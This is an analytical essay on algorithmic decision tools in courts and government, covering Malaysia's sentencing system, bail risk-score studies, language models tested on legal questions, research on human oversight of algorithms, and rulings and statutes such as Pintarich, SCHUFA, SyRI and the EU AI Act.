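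The judge or magistrate enters details of the case, and the system recommends a sentence based on past sentences in similar cases. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026), the details include the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of any drugs. The court can choose a different sentence. In GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, the region's chief judge, Abang Iskandar, said that the system had saved time and that "the discretion of the judge has never been compromised".

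The Malaysian system works from earlier judges' sentences rather than predicting reoffending as COMPAS does, so researchers cannot test it by checking who reoffends. They can test whether it makes sentences more consistent, which was its purpose, but consistency is good only if the earlier sentences were fair. MalaysiaNow (2022) reported that the developers had removed race from the inputs and that the system had learned from only five years of cases.

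Defence lawyers objected to the system from the start. At the first hearing, one claimed that it violated the constitution (The Star, *Coded justice*, 2020). Hamid Ismail, a lawyer in Sabah, complained in 2022 that courts were using the system before lawyers, judges and the public fully understood it.

MalaysiaNow reported that judges had followed the recommendation in about a third of cases, which suggests that they were not simply approving whatever the system proposed. This figure does not show whether they were right to depart from it, or whether a recommendation they rejected still influenced the sentence. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes one case in which the first court imposed a heavier sentence than the system recommended and an appeal court then reduced it without explaining why.

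In July 2021 the judiciary announced that it would extend the system in phases to Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live. The recommendations there still drew on cases from Sabah and Sarawak. Sentencing habits in those states may be a poor guide to what is fair in Kuala Lumpur, a problem similar to the one in Wisconsin and Canada.

As of July 2026 the system was still in use, and few reported cases showed how judges treated it. Malaysia had no rules specific to AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for judges. The government was drafting a general AI law. In September, The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026) reported that the digital minister expected to present it to parliament by early 2027.

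## Field studies of officials who work with algorithms

The dispute over COMPAS was mostly about the tool itself. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, argue that the wider debate has neglected how judges and other officials use risk scores in practice. Judges may ignore a biased score or follow an accurate one only for some defendants, so the harm or good a score does also depends on how they use it. Most of the field evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether someone goes home or may have to wait for trial in jail.

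### The outcomes nobody sees

Bail decisions are hard to check because a court can see whether a released person misses a court date or commits another crime, but not what a jailed person would have done if released. As a result, nobody can count the people a judge jailed needlessly. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which cases get a known outcome, or "label".

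The problem also affects programs that learn from court records. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with the same criminal record. She releases the 60 who have a relative in court to vouch for them, and 6 of those commit a new crime. A program that has only the criminal records and the outcomes of those released will estimate a 10% risk for all such defendants. If 16 of the 40 she jailed would also have committed a crime, the true risk for the whole group is 22%. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the program estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of an outcome Y given the recorded facts X and a decision D to release, but the court needs P(Y | X), the chance for everyone with those facts.

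Money bail is a further complication. When a judge requires a deposit for release, whether the defendant stays in jail depends partly on whether they can pay.

### A simulation with New York's records

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a model on the records of about 758,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. To deal with selective labels, they used differences in leniency among judges who see a similar mix of defendants.

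Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. The researchers can let the model pick 10 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 80. They know what all 80 did after release, so they can count the failures among the remaining 70 and compare them with the failures among the strict judge's 70. If the model's group has fewer, the model chose better than the strict judge.

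In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the model could cut failures by about 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing failures. A failure mainly meant missing a court date, the risk that New York's judges are supposed to assess (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and the results suggested that judges were reacting to details that had little to do with risk.

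A judge might have good reasons to depart from the model, such as keeping a single parent out of jail. The economist Ashesh Rambachan therefore looked for prediction mistakes that a judge's other aims couldn't explain. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, he estimated that at least 20% of New York City's judges systematically made such mistakes.

These results show room for improvement, but the simulation assumed that courts would always follow the model's recommendations. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia were free to ignore the scores their states gave them.

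### Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score at bail hearings and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the law. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months.

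The share released from jail rose much less, presumably because many of those people would have paid bail anyway. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the increase at 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%, compared with 37 points if judges had fully complied with the recommendations. By early 2016 more than half of the change in bail had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways". The law also changed other parts of criminal procedure at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the score caused the whole effect.

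Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. Kentucky had calculated risk scores since 1976, so the recommendations that came with the new law gave judges no new information about a defendant's risk. A recommendation of leniency still increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which suggests that judges cared about more than predicting behaviour.

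Albright's explanation is that recommendations give judges some protection from blame. When a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can cite it, while one who ignored it has to defend the decision alone. This is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, since some of the blame that would otherwise fall on the official shifts to the tool.

An earlier version of Albright's paper found that the lenient recommendations also widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. This can happen even if no judge treats the two groups differently. If judges in mostly white counties follow the recommendations and judges in more diverse counties do not, white defendants receive most of the benefit.

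In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk-scoring tool for sentencing in nonviolent felony cases, hoping to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool, but that this brought no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

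One reason was that judges continued to be lenient with young offenders, who tend to have high risk scores. By the tool's standard this was a mistake, but many people think a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime. Youth makes offenders more likely to reoffend but also less blameworthy, and a risk score measures only the likelihood of reoffending. Judges who overrode the score for this reason may have fully understood the evidence.

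### When overrides help and when they hurt

Researchers have to separate skill from strictness to judge whether an official's overrides are any good. A judge who jails more people will see fewer crimes among those released, even if the choice of whom to jail is poor. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang therefore compared bail judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. They also developed methods to estimate the outcomes that could not be observed because defendants were jailed, known as the selective labels problem.

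They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to rely more on relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking but uninformative events.

Overriding a tool at random makes decisions less accurate if the tool is usually right. Suppose a tool that recommends either release or detention is right in 70% of cases, and an official reverses 20% of its recommendations at random. The decisions will then be right in 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of cases. To improve on the tool, the official has to reverse recommendations that are more likely to be wrong than right.

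Overriding a tool is most likely to improve a decision when the official knows something relevant that the tool does not. If a defendant's record shows a missed court date and the defence lawyer produces a hospital letter for that day, the judge has good reason to discount the missed date. Officials can also use overrides to correct for cut-offs that are too harsh, or to apply a value that the tool leaves out, as with young offenders in Virginia. Overrides do harm when officials let a shocking detail in the file outweigh better evidence, or give the benefit of the doubt to some groups and not to others.

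### A randomised trial in Dane County

The strongest evidence on what happens when officials receive a score comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises its final results. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners, the judicial officers who hold first hearings after an arrest, received a risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases. The prosecution and defence saw it too. The researchers then followed the defendants for two years.

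The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and nine facts about criminal history. It gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and flags a higher risk of violent crime. A formula combines these results with local policy to recommend whether to require cash bail. Commissioners could disregard the recommendation.

The assessments moved decisions modestly in the direction of the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, for example, commissioners released fewer on a signature bond, which requires no deposit:

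| Decision | With the assessment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

But the assessment had no significant effect on the outcomes the county hoped to improve, which were new crimes, violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness. New crimes, for example, occurred in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% of those without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of partial data, had found tentative signs that the assessment made commissioners more lenient to women and stricter with high-risk men.

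Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the lack of effect. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores, so commissioners could learn little from the scores. Bail also seemed to make little difference, since the researchers estimated that it could change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. A third possible reason is that the same commissioners handled cases with and without assessments, so what they learned from the assessments may have influenced their decisions in the half of cases without them.

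### Human alone, human with score, and score alone

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) uses the trial to compare three ways of deciding. Its interim data cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. It counts two kinds of error: releasing without bail someone who then misbehaved, and requiring bail from someone who would have behaved without it.

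Selective labels hide the second kind, but randomisation makes it possible to compare the two groups anyway. Imagine 1,000 hearings in each:

- **Without the score.** Commissioners release 750 people without bail. Of these, 150 commit a new crime and 600 do not.
- **With the score.** Commissioners release 730 people without bail. Of these, 140 commit a new crime and 590 do not.

The score has prevented 10 errors of the first kind. Nobody knows how many people in either group had to post bail needlessly, but because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would have behaved if released. In the group with the score, 10 fewer of them were released, so 10 more must have had to post bail needlessly, and the total number of errors is the same.

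The real result was similar. The score did not significantly change the commissioners' overall error rate, but it made them agree with the tool somewhat more often. They went against its recommendation in 30% of cases when they could not see it and about 25% when they could.

Comparing commissioners with the score alone is harder, because the score never decided a case by itself. The tool's recommendation differed from the commissioner's decision in 284 of the 943 hearings held without the score. In 195 of those, the commissioner released someone for whom the tool recommended bail, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the commissioner required bail when the tool did not recommend it, so the outcome without bail is unknown.

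The researchers handled this by working out the best and worst cases for the tool. If 180 of the 195 people committed no violent crime, the tool would have been wrong about those 180 and the commissioners about the other 15. Even if all 89 people in the second group would have committed no violent crime, the commissioners would have made 104 errors, compared with the tool's 180.

Using a more refined version of this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that relying on the score alone would have led to needless bail more often than the commissioners' decisions did. For violent crime, the score's overall error rate was also significantly higher. These comparisons treat the two kinds of error as equally bad, so the researchers also tried counting a needless bail requirement from one-hundredth to 100 times as much as a missed crime. The evidence on violent crime favoured the commissioners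 at weights of 0.35 or more, and no weight they tried clearly favoured the tool.

This seems to contradict the New York simulation, in which a model easily beat the judges. But the New York model was trained on a very large set of records, and the simulation held the number of people jailed constant, so the model could not do worse than the judges by jailing too many people. Dane County's tool used a simple formula and recommended bail more often than commissioners imposed it. It might have done better with more lenient cut-offs, although its weak scores for missed court dates suggest the gain would have been limited.

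Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that algorithmic tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Language models as judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide on bail in the Dane County cases. It too was harsher than the commissioners and required needless bail more often. A newer model might do better, but it would still work from the same 12 facts about each person.

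In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested a different task, applying the law to agreed facts. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had used in an experiment with 31 US federal judges. The precedent supplied with the case supported the conviction in some versions and reversal in others. The defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, a difference that should not have affected the legal question.

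Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times. GPT-4o generally followed the precedent, and the defendant's character had little effect on its decisions. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only 40% of the judges did. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. Law students who had taken the same test behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

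None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, though it apparently affected the result. This bears on the argument that human decisions are more legitimate because officials can give their reasons. The sample was small, however, and judges could lawfully decline to follow the precedent. GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the longest documents, and 25 runs of one model are not equivalent to 25 independent judges.

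A second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case. A passenger injured in a car accident has suffered $750,000 in damages for pain and similar losses. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for 61 federal judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while some older models did slightly worse than the judges.

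Since there were only two possible answers, 52% is about what a coin toss would achieve. But some of the judges' departures from the law may not have been errors. In half the versions, they had to decide which state was most closely connected to the dispute, a standard that leaves room for judgement. Posner and Saran also raise the possibility that judges improve the law by departing from it when it would produce an unjust result, in which case a model that never departs from it could be dangerous.

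The experiments also left out much of what trial judges do, since the facts were already settled and nobody had to decide whether a witness was lying. They therefore don't show that these models could run a trial. But the models now apply a clear rule to given facts more reliably than the judges did, which makes them promising for checking draft decisions.

### A trial with working judges

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested a language model as an assistant for judges in Pakistan. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, which draws on Pakistani statutes and case law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course and did not receive JudgeGPT.

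Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with only the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where a model is more likely to invent something and a judge needs longer to check the answer.

Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of them, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. That matters in a country with fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and 2.26 million pending cases. The share of decisions appealed fell slightly, and the researchers found little sign that judgments were written less well or that their wording showed more gender or religious bias.

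This is much better evidence than a government's announcement, but it shows more about speed than about justice. People who cannot afford to appeal may let a wrong decision stand, and a well-written judgment can still reach the wrong result. In a stronger test, experienced judges would reassess a sample of cases without knowing which of the original judges had used the tool.

Officials' use of AI is also spreading without trials of the tools. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 US federal judges. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI* (2026), 61.6% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 5.4% did so daily. Only 112 judges responded, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to do so.

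### Human oversight as a safeguard

Governments often defend these tools by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require such oversight and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that the evidence suggests they cannot. Requiring oversight then gives a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools and avoid responsibility when the tools cause harm.

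In three experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow a prediction attributed to an algorithm than one attributed to a human expert. The prediction was about a teacher's performance and conflicted with other evidence. The experiments tested the common fear that automation bias will lead officials to approve a tool's mistakes.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or a person, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. It is a problem for human oversight because an official who accepts the tool's warnings about one group but questions them about another can introduce bias even if the tool is unbiased.

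The third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but participants in the first two experiments were ordinary citizens, so the difference might also be due to chance or to officials' training. The teachers in all three experiments were hypothetical, so the answers did not affect anyone's career.

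The field studies do not support the idea that officials approve whatever a computer proposes. Judges in Kentucky mostly drifted back to their old habits, and commissioners in Dane County rejected a quarter of the recommendations they saw. Green's argument holds in a different form, because officials who disagree with a tool often do so in the wrong cases. Automation bias may still be a serious problem in other jobs. A benefits caseworker with a few minutes per file and a target to meet has less opportunity to disagree than a judge, who is used to deciding independently.

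Oversight did help in Dane County, where commissioners made fewer errors than the tool would have made alone. Their power to overrule it protected defendants from needless bail. But they did just as well without the tool, so oversight mostly protected people from a risk the county had itself introduced. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public approves it. Dane County did commission a randomized trial, but it began giving the assessment to commissioners in all eligible cases in January 2020, four years before the final report found no benefit (Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

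The American judges in these studies largely remained in charge, since they could reject a recommendation and often did. But a recommendation can change which decision is safer for a judge's reputation, as in Kentucky, and a judge who is fully in control can still make the outcome worse. A law that requires human review can guarantee that someone has the power to disagree, but not that this power improves outcomes. To find out whether it does, an agency would have to record each override and its result, and withhold the score in a random sample of cases, as Dane County did for two and a half years.

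## What courts and statutes require

The law on automated decisions has grown out of claims by people who want something specific, such as lower tax, a phone contract or more hours of home care. Courts therefore rule on narrow questions, beginning with who made the decision, and seldom on whether a government may let a computer decide.

### Who is the decider?

Statutes usually give a power to a named official, such as a minister or tax commissioner. If a computer produces the result, someone could argue that the official never used the power. Deeming clauses prevent this argument. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Under Australian social security law, the department head may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the law treats each decision as the department head's own.

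A deeming clause, which treats a computer's decision as an official's, gives the claimant someone to appeal against but does not make the decision correct. Australia had such a clause throughout Robodebt, and the government still had to concede in Amato's case that it had no lawful basis for her debt. The official named in the clause may also be unable to give reasons for the decision.

Without such a clause, a court may have to work out whether a computer's output is a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter offered to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest, if he paid by January 30, 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank,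 borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then said he still owed the remaining interest, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a small part of it.

AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains Pintarich's argument that the letter had already used up the tax office's power to cancel the interest, so the office could not decide again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018), two of the three judges agreed with his reading of the letter but ruled against him. They held that this decision required a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

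Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official was following the agency's normal practices and whether the public would take the result for a decision. He warned that the majority's approach would let an agency disown its own letters by pointing to what an official had been thinking. The majority replied that a letter would rarely differ from what the official had in mind, but Kerr doubted this, given that agencies are automating more of their work. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. *‘It is a bad look’*, a journal article about the case, takes its title from a senior tax official's description of the affair.

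The computer in this case only filled in a template, so the ruling is not directly about machines that decide. But if every decision needs a mental process, a fully automatic output is not a decision. An agency could then disown a result that favoured the claimant, and a claimant with a bad result might have no decision for a court to review. The majority accepted, however, that their test might not suit every issue. *Deliberation and automation*, another article on the case, argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision" in Australia's judicial review statute. A deeming clause is a more certain remedy, provided it covers the relevant power.

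Scholars disagree about whether the US Constitution lets an agency rely on a machine once Congress has given the agency an intelligible principle to follow. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that it usually does. They reasoned that designers must state mathematically what a model should achieve before it can learn, which is often more precise than anything Congress writes, and that the model has no private interests that might tempt it to abuse the power.

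In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that Congress gives agencies power because of their expertise and their ability to respond to circumstances, and that an agency weakens this justification when it relies on a system its own staff do not understand. As Abiri notes, they also warn that an agency can change its rules by updating a model, without the public comment that a new regulation would require.

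Coglianese and Lehr have the stronger constitutional argument, since courts have accepted very vague principles from Congress. But a precise goal can still be the wrong one. For example, a benefits agency could tell a model to minimise overpayments, although the statute also requires the agency to pay everyone who is eligible. Courts can correct this by interpreting the statute. Caputo points out that the Supreme Court no longer tells judges to defer to an agency's reading of its own statute, and there is no obvious reason to defer more when that reading is built into software. In practice, American claimants have won with more modest arguments about notice and due process.

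### When is a decision "automated"?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from certain automated decisions. It applies only when a decision is about an individual, is based solely on automated processing, and has legal effects or significantly affects the person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The word "solely" seems to leave a large loophole, because an agency could have an official sign every result.

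The EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed this loophole in a case about private credit. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a German consumer who was refused credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The consumer asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase the data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

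In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The court relied on the German judges' account that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", a passage that Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* highlights. Without this ruling, the consumer might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know the formula and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

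According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they have not objected. The consumer had won on the meaning of the law but had not yet obtained the information or the erasure. Michalsons notes that the case went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

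Article 22 covers public bodies as well as companies. An agency that defends its model by saying that an official signs every refusal can now expect a court to ask how often the official disagrees. Court commissioners in Dane County rejected about a quarter of the recommendations they saw, which would support such a defense, whereas approving 99 out of 100 would not. The CJEU did not set a percentage, so it is uncertain how courts would treat rates in between.

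Article 22 also permits automated decisions that EU or national law authorises, if that law includes suitable safeguards. A parliament can therefore pass a law allowing a computer to assess tax returns, while companies cannot create such an exception for themselves. For public bodies, Article 22 mostly requires a statute and a way for people to challenge the result.

### What must the government disclose?

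The Dutch system SyRI combined records from several public bodies to look for benefit and tax fraud. Its rules allowed 17 categories of data, and The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that fell outside them. The model gave points for each sign of possible fraud. If the total passed a cut-off and analysts thought the case worth investigating, the labour inspectorate could submit a "risk report", which stayed on a register for up to two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned.

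Rights groups, two individuals and a trade union federation challenged SyRI. The government told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree and was not self-learning, but it would not disclose the model, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check this description or tell whether the model was biased against poor people or immigrants. Bias was a serious concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem neighbourhoods.

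The court held that the legislation breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough, and no independent body checked beforehand whether each project needed so much data. But the court did not rule out risk profiling, and it accepted that fighting fraud was a "pressing social need", a finding that *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* (OpenGlobalRights) describes as disappointing.

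The court did not decide whether SyRI fell under Article 22, but it found that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if no investigation follows. Together with the later SCHUFA ruling, this finding suggests that a fraud flag could count as an automated decision if officials almost always act on it.

The claimants won a declaration that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, according to the court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. Privacy First, a campaign group, says the government did not appeal. The ruling did not end similar scoring elsewhere. Rotterdam had stopped using SyRI in 2019 but kept ranking welfare recipients with its own model until 2021.

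*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) concerned what the state had to tell the public before it adopted an algorithm. Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses decided how many hours each person needed until 2016, when the state began using a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to a set of questions. The claimants alleged that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected them while the case continued.

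In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled against the state. He found that the Arkansas Department of Human Services' public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*. He barred the department from using the formula until it had properly adopted a rule. The Associated Press (2018) reported that about 8,000 people were affected. A week after the ruling, the judge held the department in contempt for violating his order, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*.

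The ruling gave the claimants a reprieve and a public debate, but it did not bring back the nurses' discretion, and the state could still cut the claimants' hours. The federal Medicaid agency, which helps fund the care, told Arkansas that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The state then took the formula through the required procedure. The newspaper's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* reports that a legislative panel approved it, although the claimants' lawyer said it gave most people about five hours of care a day, compared with eight before 2016.

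In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged the formula that set their care budgets. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, claiming it was a trade secret. Once the claimants could examine it, they showed that the state had built it from unreliable data. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process. The state later agreed in a settlement to replace it.

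In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much detail people can demand about automated decisions. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

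The second ruling concerned BOSCO, a program that Spain uses to check who qualifies for an electricity discount. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO was refusing some eligible people, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to the code.

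The Austrian customer gained an explanation she could use, but one customer's explanation would not reveal a mistake that affected thousands of others. Source code can reveal such a mistake to a programmer, though it means little to a pensioner who has lost a discount. Lazar's argument that governments owe explanations to the whole community supports the Spanish ruling, while Vredenburgh's argument for an individual right to explanation supports the CJEU's. Source code would also be less useful if BOSCO were a learned model, because its decisions would depend heavily on its training data.

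### May a judge use a chatbot?

In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ordered an insurer to cover costs connected with an autistic boy's therapy. The written judgment included legal questions the judge had asked ChatGPT, along with its answers. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024.

The court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It allowed judges to use such tools for support, for example to improve a text, but not to replace their own reasoning about the facts and the law. Judges must disclose what they used and check the answers. The court also ordered the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines, which it did that December.

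This division of labour is sensible but difficult to enforce. The ruling depended on the order in which the judge had worked, much as the *Loomis* ruling depended on a judge's assurance that a risk score had not changed the sentence. A judge who asks a chatbot first and then writes reasons to fit its answer could produce the same text.

Checking is easier to enforce because outsiders can look up the cases a judgment cites. In October 2025, two US federal judges acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to draft rulings that the judges had since withdrawn because of errors. The errors became public because lawyers noticed them.

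### What newer statutes add

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires checks before and during use, whereas court cases usually begin after someone has suffered harm. *Annex III* of the Act lists the uses it treats as high-risk. They include systems that authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, estimate the risk of reoffending or examine asylum applications, and systems that help judges apply the law. According to *Recital 58*, people who claim benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in their dealings with the authorities.

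Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies will have to assign that oversight to competent staff, tell people when a system helps make decisions about them, and assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III. High-risk systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A person whose benefit depends on an existing model may therefore wait more than three and a half years for these protections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation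 Timeline* cites delays in writing technical standards and notes that several countries had still not appointed authorities to supervise certain systems.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a public body bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output, even if an official made the final choice. This goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR. The 2026 amendments did not postpone the article that creates this right but did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

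One amendment already in force could help auditors. It allows developers and public bodies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but does not require them to look for bias.

The Act leaves out some important software. Its definition of AI does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably have excluded Robodebt's averaging and BOSCO. The European Commission also excludes tools that only direct a benefit application to the right office, which is reasonable as long as the tool does not also assess the applicant.

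Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition inherited from the EU. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, and disability benefit decisions usually do because they involve health records. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so an official's signature alone should not exempt it from the safeguards.

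Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires more checks as the possible harm increases. Federal institutions must assess a system's impact and publish the results before using it. They must also give notice and explain their decisions. At the two highest of four impact levels, a person must make the final decision. But the directive is an instruction to institutions, so someone who loses a benefit generally has to rely on ordinary administrative law in court.

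US federal guidance has the same weakness. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced its 2024 memorandum with M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. It gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system, but officials can grant waivers. A later administration can also rewrite the memorandum without Congress, and it does not bind states, which run programmes like Arkansas's home care and Michigan's unemployment insurance.

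Australia's government accepted the Robodebt royal commission's call for a consistent legal framework and held a consultation that closed in January 2025. Under a narrower reform that takes effect on December 10, 2026, federal agencies and many companies will have to state in their privacy policies which significant decisions computer programs make or substantially assist, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. People could have learned from such a policy that Robodebt existed, but not that it averaged their income.

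### Do courts object to automation itself?

One way to find out is to ask what each government would have had to change in order to keep its system:

| System | What the court found wrong | What would have answered the objection |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Secret model, too few safeguards | Disclosure or other strong safeguards, and independent review |
| Arkansas's care formula | Inadequate public notice | Adopting the same formula properly |
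| Idaho's budget formula | Arbitrary results from unreliable data | A better formula |
| BOSCO | Secret source code | Releasing the code |

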